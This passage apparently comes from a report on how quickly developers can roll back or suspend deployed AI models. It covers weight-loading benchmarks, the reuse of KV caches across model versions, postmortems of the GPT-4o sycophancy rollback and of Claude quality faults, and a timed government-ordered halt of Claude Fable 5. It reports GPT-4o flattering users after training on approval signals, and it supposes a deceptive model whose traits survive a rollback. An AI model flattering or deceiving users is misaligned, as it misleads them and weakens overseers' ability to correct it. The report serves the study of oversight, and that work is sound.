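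Jiang and colleagues speed up the transfer by sending only the values that have changed, about 1 to 2% of the total in a typical training step. Two public releases may be many steps apart, so a patch between them would probably save less. For most of the weights, the patch is a list of bits to flip, and flipping the same bits again restores the old value. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a hazard because a server that applied a patch twice by mistake would undo it. But a server that had kept the patch could perhaps reapply it on purpose to reverse most of an update without fetching anything.

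A server that fails halfway through such an update may hold a mix of old and new values that matches neither version. When Jiang and colleagues killed machines during updates, their system repaired the others by sending the complete changed values, which took about 1.6 times as long as a first attempt.

| Source | Model and hardware | Measured time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 billion weights, six replicas, on a cluster of 32 A800 GPUs | 1.2 seconds | About 2 seconds from each machine's main memory |
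| PyPI | Kimi K2 (1 trillion), 16 replicas on 256 H20 GPUs | 21.5 seconds | 15.5 seconds for one replica on 16 GPUs |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3 (235 billion), 8 H800 GPUs | 10.3 seconds | 12.9 seconds with their earlier transfer software |
| *fabric-lib* | Kimi K2, from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs | 1.2 seconds | 10 to 100 seconds for earlier systems |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1 trillion weights, between two AWS regions | 87.5 minutes | 12 to 40 times faster when sending only changes, for models of 30 billion to 1 trillion weights |

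The 100 seconds that the invented example allows for loading therefore looks slow inside one well-connected data centre, but is far too short between regions.

### Keeping the old version loaded

Rollback is quickest during a staged rollout, while old replicas are still running, because no model has to be loaded. The rollback then takes only as long as a routing change takes to spread. A developer can keep this option open by leaving the old replicas running for some days after the new version has reached everyone.

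A standby fleet requires extra accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). In Moonshot's benchmark, one replica of Kimi K2 occupies 16 GPUs. If a developer served a model of that size with 1,000 replicas, the fleet would have 16,000 GPUs, and a full standby fleet would need another 16,000 that would be idle on most days. Keeping 50 replicas of the old model would take 800 GPUs. These could carry about 5% of the traffic and supply weights for other machines to copy, but the developer would still have to reload the rest of the fleet.

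Fitting both versions on the same GPUs is difficult. In the compact format that Moonshot tested, Kimi K2's weights take up about a terabyte, or some 60 GB on each of the 16 GPUs, and a second set of weights would use memory that the replica needs for its users' conversations. *ShuntServe* (2026) describes a way to start new serving software beside the old on the same machine with almost no downtime, by letting both use one set of weights in memory. That helps when an operator replaces a failed machine, but two versions of a model have different weights, so they cannot share one set.

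Keeping the old version in main memory costs less than keeping it loaded on GPUs, because it ties up no accelerators. Moving the weights to the GPUs takes a little time, but this seems the better choice for most developers unless even that short delay would be too long.

Running a fleet efficiently can make rollback slower. Zhang and colleagues found that adding replicas only when demand rose used about half as much GPU time as running enough for the peak all day, and met the same response-time targets. But an operator could use the spare servers kept for the peak to roll back in large batches, and a developer that has matched its fleet closely to demand has fewer of them.

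### Why the old conversations have to be read again

Even an instant change of weights leaves some work to redo. As a model reads a conversation, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (a word or part of a word). To process later tokens, the model uses the keys to find relevant earlier ones and draws information from their values. The replica stores these lists in a key-value cache to avoid rereading the whole conversation for each new token.

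In a typical layer, the key is *k = W_K h* and the value is *v = W_V h*, where *h* is a list of numbers representing the token at that point in the model, and *W_K* and *W_V* are part of the weights. Another version has different *W_K* and *W_V*, and its *h* differs too, because earlier layers computed it with different weights. If the two versions have different designs, the keys and values may not even be the right size. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) notes more generally that moving a cache to another machine does not make it usable by a model with a different internal representation. If the designs match, the cache loads without an error, but it contains the other version's keys and values.

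An updated model can sometimes reuse its predecessor's cache without losing accuracy. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave updated models their predecessors' caches and asked them to find one entry in a long list. With lists of 32,000 tokens, accuracy stayed at 98% for an update of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and rose from 86% to 91% for GLM-5.3, but fell from 55% to 13% for an update of Qwen3. Tests in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also produced both gains and losses. An operator would therefore have to test each pair of versions before relying on reuse, which is hard to do in an emergency.

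A cache can also carry behaviour from one model version to another, which is more worrying for a rollback on safety grounds. Tao and colleagues took the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had not yet had its later training, and gave it a cache from the finished model. With its own cache, the base version typically repeated the question and scored zero. With the finished model's cache, it got 91% right at 2,000 tokens, although its weights had not changed. A rollback would likewise pass a cache from a later version to an earlier one. If a developer rolled back a model that deceived users, the restored version might continue their conversations with some of the same tendencies. This is only a possibility, because the experiment tested how a model answers a simple instruction, not deception. Even if the operator deleted the cache, the bad version's replies would remain in the text of the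 conversation.

Operators can also reuse old caches by accident. Many fleets have a shared store from which any replica can fetch a cache. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined three programs that connect replicas to such stores, and none of them labelled entries with the version of the weights. In a simulated update, a replica that restarted partway through received the old version's entries for all 100 test requests. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.92 when the labels included the version. The harm varied by model in other tests, which used pairs of versions trained to give opposite answers. It fell from 14 percentage points in the smallest model to a statistically insignificant 1.4 points in the largest. Still, a rollback restarts many replicas while the store is full of the bad version's entries.

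The safe course is to throw the caches away. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically whenever new weights arrive. The replicas must then reread every active conversation. Ren and colleagues report that one AI service typically has a 90% cache hit rate. If that figure counts tokens, emptying the caches would briefly raise the work of reading prompts tenfold. Rereading a single long conversation can also be slow. In the *fabric-lib* tests, a Qwen3 model needed almost 17 seconds to read 128,000 tokens. An operator may have to readmit users gradually, because a sudden return of traffic can overload a restarting service.

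### What laboratory times leave out

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took about 24 hours. That is about six times as long as the slower case in the invented example and thousands of times as long as the transfers engineers have measured in data centres. Experiments are timed from when a researcher gives the command, and neither formula includes the time to detect a problem or decide what to do about it. Either step could easily take longer than the rollback itself.

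Experiments also tend to use one kind of GPU at a time. In a mixed fleet, a rollback is complete only when the slowest kind of hardware has finished. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that serves about 100 models at the Chinese company Alibaba. It reports that some bugs appear only under sustained traffic, on mixed hardware or at the scale of a whole fleet. A new model at Alibaba therefore goes through six stages of readiness and must handle a limited amount of real traffic before it takes the full load. An earlier version has an advantage over a hurried repair because it has already passed these tests, though the operator may need to repeat some of them if the serving software has changed since.

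Machines break during long operations. Ren and colleagues counted 382 failures in a month at one financial technology company, with an average repair time of 160 minutes. At that rate of about one failure every two hours, about two failures would occur during a 3.9-hour rollback there.

Live traffic slows loading further. Zhang and colleagues found that when weight transfers competed with users' requests for the same network links, loading took 1.5 times as long and the slowest replies took longer too. Moonshot's tool has a separate method for loading new replicas without disturbing those already running. In the benchmark on 256 GPUs, this method took 34.5 seconds to update 16 of them, longer than the standard method took to update all 256.

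None of these experiments includes a partner. The developer cannot enter the account that runs its model on Amazon Bedrock, so the time calculated by either formula begins only when AWS acts. The developer may not know how many servers AWS would take out of service at once, or whether AWS has kept the earlier version.

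## Developers' own accounts of rollbacks

Software companies often publish a postmortem after something goes wrong, explaining the cause and what they will change. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written postmortems about updates that made a model worse. These reports cover noticing the problem, finding its cause and deciding to act, which are steps that laboratory timings leave out. Outsiders can check few of the dates in them because they lack the writers' access to logs and engineers.

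### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The rollout finished on Friday, and Sam Altman said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called it the fastest update the company had shipped for the main GPT-4o line, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

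The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health. According to OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

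OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and says it knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a Tuesday post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), Altman wrote that the rollback had started "last night" and was complete for free users, and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

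The episode therefore lasted about five days. OpenAI took the first three days to detect the problem, or two if timing starts when the rollout finished. It changed the prompt within hours of concluding that something was wrong. Most of another day seems to have passed before the rollback started on Monday night, and the rollback took the fifth day.

OpenAI arguably detected the problem a day before the Sunday it gives as the date. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) includes a report from 26 April in which Altman admitted that the model still "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix. The word "still" suggests that he saw this as an old fault rather than a result of the update, but the head of the company had already noticed the flattery. OpenAI probably decided on Sunday that the problem was serious enough to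 act on.

### The prompt change and the 24 hours

A system prompt is text, so a developer can change it without reloading any weights. OpenAI says its prompt change quickly reduced much of the harm, but it published no measurements. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that prompting could do much, arguing that sycophancy learned in training is in the weights and a developer cannot simply switch it off. OpenAI also replaced the weights, so it apparently did not think the prompt change was enough. A prompt would be a much weaker stopgap for a model that deceived its users, because a prompt works only as far as the model follows it.

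OpenAI said it spread the rollback over a day "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the deployment". Since loading weights inside a data centre can take seconds or minutes, the company probably moved its servers in small batches and watched each batch. It did not explain why free users came first, but it may have wanted to find any problems with the restored version before paying customers did.

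The original rollout had also taken one to two days, so OpenAI removed the update about as quickly as it had installed it. It may have run its usual procedure in reverse. The 24 hours are good evidence of how long a careful rollback took at one of the world's largest AI services, but not of how fast OpenAI could have gone if it had been willing to risk an outage.

### Why OpenAI launched the update

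OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, with scores from several sources. For the April update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

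Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But in such trials OpenAI measures, among other things, how often users press thumbs up. Training had rewarded the model for earning that same approval, so a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company launched the model because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

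A slower rollout might not have helped. Releasing a version to a few users first gives early warning only if the developer measures what has gone wrong, and the results of OpenAI's trial had wrongly favoured the update. The company afterwards promised six improvements, including tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers and a rule that bad behaviour can block a launch. None of the six would make a rollback faster. Those priorities seem reasonable, since OpenAI took about three times as long to notice the problem as to reverse the update.

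### Whether the update reached the API

OpenAI's two posts describe an update and a rollback in ChatGPT but do not mention the API. At the time, developers could request the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest. The Decoder reported on 26 April that the alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, which would mean other companies' products got the sycophantic version too. Neowin, however, reported that the update was not yet available through the API.

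Neowin was probably right. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in March 2025, it confirmed separately, through its developer account, that the alias had also changed, as Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*. This suggests that the alias did not change automatically with ChatGPT. OpenAI may have reversed the April update to ChatGPT before anyone changed the alias.

OpenAI still offers an alias of this kind, chat-latest, which points to the newest model in ChatGPT's paid plans. The company updated the alias on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), and recommends other models for products in regular use. If a version behind the alias misbehaved, OpenAI would have to repoint it as well as roll back ChatGPT.

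### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude got worse answers although nobody had changed the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems around the model. Anthropic was serving Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers could reach it through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

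From 5 August, a router sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer prompts, and these servers gave worse answers to ordinary ones. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing that sent many more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September.

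On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its API. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random among the likely ones. The model is spread over many TPUs, so finding the most likely tokens means comparing numbers held on different chips. Anthropic did this with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. The compiler fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude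 the most probable token.

Anthropic had unknowingly suppressed this fault since December 2024, when its engineers added a workaround for a related problem. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 the engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. Rolling back the new code helped because it restored the workaround. A rollback can work even when nobody understands the fault, but someone still has to identify which change to reverse.

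That was difficult with three faults at once, because each produced different symptoms on different systems, and the compiler fault could appear or disappear depending on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic knew that complaints had jumped on 29 August but did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Reversing that change would presumably have returned the misrouting to its earlier level.

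Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not examine the faulty answers. Two of the three faults occurred only on TPUs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether using three kinds of hardware was worth the harm to development speed and customer experience.

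### Fixing one model at a time

Anthropic rolled back the corrupted-text change first on Opus 4.1, where it had noticed the problem. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a status notice in which the company reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. Anthropic blamed a new version of its serving software, which it had since rolled back for that model. This appears to be the corrupted-text fault, since the dates match. Anthropic had also found the problem in Opus 4 and was still rolling back the change there. It did not roll back the change on Sonnet 4 until 2 September, five days after Opus 4.1.

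Anthropic also handled the compiler fault one model at a time. It rolled back the change on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, then matched users' complaints about Opus 3 to the same cause and rolled that model back on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. When several models share serving software, a developer that suspects a recent change could reverse it on all of them at once. This might undo useful work on unaffected models, but it would have spared Opus 3's users another eight days of possible errors.

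### Sessions tied to one server

The misrouting affected some users much more than the percentages suggest because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

Suppose that every user sends 20 messages during an hour when 16% of requests go to the wrong kind of server. If the router chose a server separately for each message, 97% of users would get at least one bad answer, but the average user would get only about three. If it kept each user on their first server, 16% of users would get 20 bad answers and the rest would get none. Claude's routing was somewhere between these extremes. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

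Sticky routing also makes complaints harder to interpret, because one user can report that the model has been useless all afternoon while a colleague using the same model sees nothing wrong. It can also slow a repair, because if the corrected rule applies only to new conversations, those already on the wrong server stay there until they end. The operator can move them when it deploys the fix, but the new servers must then reprocess those conversations.

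### How long the routing fix took to spread

Anthropic finished rolling out the fix of 4 September on its own platform and on Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. Developers rarely publish how long a correction takes to reach a partner's cloud. The partners do not seem to have caused most of the delay, since the rollout took up to 12 days on Anthropic's own platform and only about two more on Bedrock.

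An operator in a hurry can spread a routing change in minutes, so most of the 12 days probably went on testing and a gradual release. There was little reason to hurry on the partners' platforms, because the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and fewer than one request in 250,000 on Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither platform. The two weeks are therefore weak evidence of how quickly AWS would remove a dangerous model. The fix was also a correction to routing, and an order to delete weights may follow a different process.

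Anthropic gave different end dates for the misrouting. *Model output quality* (2025), on its status page, announced on 9 September that the misrouting had lasted 30 days, from 5 August to 4 September, and that the incident was resolved. According to the postmortem, the rollout of the fix continued until 18 September, when the last platform was corrected, 44 days after the first bad request. The status page lists only Anthropic's own services, which explains why it omitted Bedrock, but the rollout on Anthropic's own platform was also incomplete on 9 September.

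The final date, when the fix finished reaching Bedrock, is also slightly uncertain. The postmortem gives it as 18 September but is itself dated 17 September. Anthropic may have added the date later or published the date it expected.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained another decline in quality, this time in Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. It again attributed the decline to three changes, none of which altered model weights. The API was unaffected.

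On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. It had known about the complaints for weeks, so it spent most of those 34 days deciding what to do about them.

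On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, so the model lost its reasons for earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic released the fix on 10 April.

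On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, several overlapping changes looked from outside like one general decline, and Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce it. This time Anthropic immediately ruled out its API and serving software, which it had not managed the year before. It may have learned from the earlier episode, but it did not explain how it ruled them out.

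When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the code containing the forgetting bug, along with the other code needed to understand it, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew the code was faulty when it ran this test, but a reviewer that catches such a bug before release would make the rollback unnecessary.

### Rolling back software on users' machines

Claude Code runs on users' own computers and sends requests to Anthropic's servers, so the developer can't reload the program as it would reload a replica. Instead, the developer usually "rolls forward" by publishing a newer version without the bad change, which each computer has to install. Anthropic fixed the forgetting bug in version 2.1.101 and removed the length limits in version 2.1.116.

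A user may also have to restart the program. Once the forgetting bug started, Claude Code kept sending the API requests to discard old reasoning for as long as that copy of the program ran. Someone who had left it open since 9 April could still have had the bug on the 12th, even if the new version was already on the computer's disk. A company that approves software updates before staff can install them could have had the bug for longer. "Fixed on April 10" is therefore the date a good version became available. Anthropic has not published figures on how quickly people installed it.

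The developer still controls the servers the program depends on. It could refuse requests from faulty versions, which would force users to update but interrupt their work. For the forgetting bug, it could perhaps have made the API ignore the request to discard old reasoning. A developer that wants quick control can also keep settings and prompts on its servers, where a change reaches each installation the next time it connects.

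### Other reversals at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on 6 June 2025 the company was rolling back another update, a new version of the smaller reasoning model o4-mini. It had deployed this version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring then detected an increase in "content flags", presumably marks that a filter puts on material that may break OpenAI's rules.

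This is the only rollback described here that a company attributed to automatic detection. The filters already detected the kind of material the new o4-mini was producing more often, but nobody had built a similar check for flattery before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote the note during the rollback and gave no completion time.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and accidentally shortened a third, Extended, which people choose when they want the model to think for longer. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later. Changing one setting should be quick, so most of that time probably passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the mistake or decided to correct it.

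OpenAI has also reversed a retirement. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. The removal surprised many users, as *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes, and thousands of people reportedly complained. By 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Altman had announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users.

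OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within a week because it had removed the model from ChatGPT without destroying the weights. GPT-4o then stayed in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it there in February 2026. A company that can restore a retired model this easily has a fallback if the replacement fails.

### The times compared

Most companies published only the dates on which they made a change and reversed it. For these cases, the table shows only the total time between the two dates, which covers noticing the fault, finding the cause, deciding what to do and doing it.

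| Case | What the company reversed or corrected | Time to detect and decide | Time to reverse | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Model version | About 3 days to the prompt change, 4 to the start of the rollback | About 24 hours | ChatGPT; probably not the API |
| o4-mini update, June 2025 | Model version | Less than a week | Not published | Not specified |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Availability in the app | Total of 6 days or less | Included in the total | ChatGPT, paying users |
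| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | Routing rules | 30 days | Up to 12 days; 14 on Bedrock | Anthropic's platform, Vertex AI, Bedrock |
| Claude corrupted text, August 2025 | Server configuration | Total of 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1, 8 days for Sonnet 4 | Included in the total | Anthropic's platform |
| Claude compiler fault, August 2025 | Code for choosing tokens | Total of 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | Included in the total | Anthropic's platform |
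| GPT-5.2 thinking time, January 2026 | Setting | Total of 25 days | Included in the total | ChatGPT |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March 2026 | Default setting | Total of 34 days | Included in the total | Claude Code |
| Claude Code forgetting bug, March 2026 | Program on users' machines | 15 days to the fixed version | Depends on when users update | Claude Code and related products |
| Claude Code length limits, April 2026 | System prompt | 4 days to the corrected version | Depends on when users update | Claude Code and related products |

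A fault that takes more work to reverse does not necessarily last longer. Replacing GPT-4o's weights across ChatGPT was far more work than restoring a thinking-time setting, yet the faulty setting lasted five times as long as the GPT-4o update. The update immediately drew public complaints, whereas it is much harder to notice that a model is thinking for too little time.

Companies tend to write a long public explanation when many users have complained, so the table probably has too many slow cases. If engineers catch a bad version in its first hour and move the traffic back, the company may never mention it, or may give it one sentence in the release notes, as OpenAI did with o4-mini. The table also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, which would have lasted longest. For both reasons, an average of these times would not mean much.

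The companies also treated all of these as quality problems and kept serving users while they prepared a correction. OpenAI could have blocked the new GPT-4o on the Sunday night and sent everyone to another model or an error message. But it had a prompt change that seemed to help and an earlier version to restore, so cutting off a service with 500 million weekly users over excessive flattery would have been hard to justify.

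## A worldwide suspension ordered by a government: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide a few hours after receiving an order from the US government, with no corrected version ready to replace them. Anthropic has not published an engineer's account of that evening, but much of the halt can be timed from other sources. Several companies posted timestamped notices, and one outsider sent one of the models a message about once a minute until it stopped answering.

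### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

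Fable 5 reached many channels on its first day. AWS (2026) opened it to all customers, and Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, announced it for Google Cloud. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's platform for software developers, began adding it to its Copilot assistant in ten places, from its website to its phone apps. Anthropic soon said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Far fewer probably depended on it by the Friday, since GitHub was still rolling it out and its business customers had to switch it on themselves.

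Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that an organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecoms customer when the government asked. Cutting off a single customer is the easiest kind of halt because the developer knows which key to refuse.

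### Amazon's warning and a 90-minute deadline

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 soon after its release and found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which Amazon reported to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

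A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned at 1pm Eastern Time (ET) on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Both models were still running at 2:30pm, when the deadline would have expired. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, summarising a report by Politico, describes tense calls that Dario Amodei had with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and Bessent.

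The Commerce Department then issued a legal order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received it at 5:21pm, and press accounts agree to within about 20 minutes. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, says Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He relied on export-control law, though lawyers dispute whether it covers a model that people use over the internet.

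### Timing the cut-off

Anthropic posted a notice headed "We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5" at 12:50am on 13 June, according to *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) on Pulsetic, a site that copies fault notices from companies' public status pages and records their times. Pulsetic gives no time zone, but IsDown, a similar site, labels the same time as UTC, which makes it 8:50pm ET on 12 June.

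AWS posted its own notice at 01:26 UTC (9:26pm ET), according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). That was about half an hour before Anthropic's own API stopped serving the model. Misreading 01:26 as Eastern Time would place the notice more than three hours after the API stopped. AWS filed the notice under its northern Virginia region, but wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

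The most precise measurement comes from Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. At 9:01pm he could still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code. He then ran a script that sent the word "hi" to the model through Anthropic's API about once a minute. The 36th attempt succeeded at 9:57:59pm and the 37th failed at 9:59:00pm.

| Time (ET) | Event | Time since the order | What the interval measures |
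|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00pm | Government reportedly sets a 90-minute deadline | 4 h 21 min before | How long the two sides argued before the order |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the order | 0 | |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min | Time to a public announcement |
| 9:26pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min | The longest Anthropic can have taken to ask AWS |
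| 9:57:59pm | Willison gets his last answer | 4 h 37 min | How long one customer certainly kept access |
| 9:59:00pm | Willison gets his first refusal | 4 h 38 min | Time to block that customer on Anthropic's API |
| 11:04pm | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min | Time for one app to tell its users |
| 4:25am, 13 June | Netlify reports failing requests | 11 h 4 min | Time for one reseller to tell its customers |

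Anthropic announced the suspension before it had fully taken effect. At least one customer could still use Fable 5 for more than an hour after the notice went up. An official who relied on the status page would have concluded that the halt took about three and a half hours, when it took over an hour longer.

Willison tested one account from one place, and Anthropic may have cut others off earlier or later. His result is probably typical, since Axios and Herrera and Nolan also put the end of access at about 10pm. His very short messages show when Anthropic's gateway began refusing his new requests, but not when the last replica finished a request it had already accepted. AWS had advertised Fable 5 for long tasks that run without human help, so some work may have continued after 9:59pm.

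Anthropic has not explained what it did during the four hours and 38 minutes. A block can spread through a fleet in minutes, so engineering probably took only a small part of that time. The company also had to read the order, work out whom it covered, prepare a statement and contact its partners. Amodei and other executives were still arguing with officials after learning that the controls were coming. Anthropic might have acted much faster if it had agreed with the order or had rehearsed responding to one.

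### The other channels

Outside Anthropic's own services, the suspension is best documented on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's notice shows that Anthropic had made the request by 9:26pm, but not when AWS carried it out, and nobody seems to have published a probe of Bedrock from that night. The notice does suggest that having to ask a partner to act need not delay a suspension by days. The routing correction of September 2025 had taken two weeks to reach Bedrock, but that was a minor repair and this was an emergency.

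GitHub added a note dated 12 June to its launch announcement, saying that it had suspended Fable 5 "across all GitHub Copilot experiences" from that day, but it gave no hour. Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published removal times for Google Cloud and Foundry, respectively. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), a consultant's commentary from 15 June, mentions that the suspension had affected some access through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, but this is thin evidence and also gives no time. We can therefore only infer that Google and Microsoft closed their channels the same evening. The inference is reasonable because Anthropic announced a suspension for all customers and the penalties for breaking the order were severe.

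Companies that build on Claude took longer to tell their customers. Notion, which makes a notes and documents app, announced at 03:04 UTC that it had disabled Fable 5, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Netlify, a web-hosting company that also sells access to AI models, acknowledged at 08:25 UTC that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). The requests had presumably been failing for more than six hours by then. A reseller's notice doesn't reliably show when a model stopped, because the reseller may have been slow to write it.

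This halt was easier than many would be. Fable 5 was three days old, so customers had had little time to rebuild their products around it. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, was still running, so Anthropic did not have to load an old model before blocking the new one. Everyone involved could cite a legal order, so no partner had to be persuaded on a Friday night that the danger was real. A developer withdrawing a two-year-old model on its own judgement, after retiring its earlier models, would have none of these advantages.

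### Why an order about foreigners stopped the model for everyone

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Lutnick's letter allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

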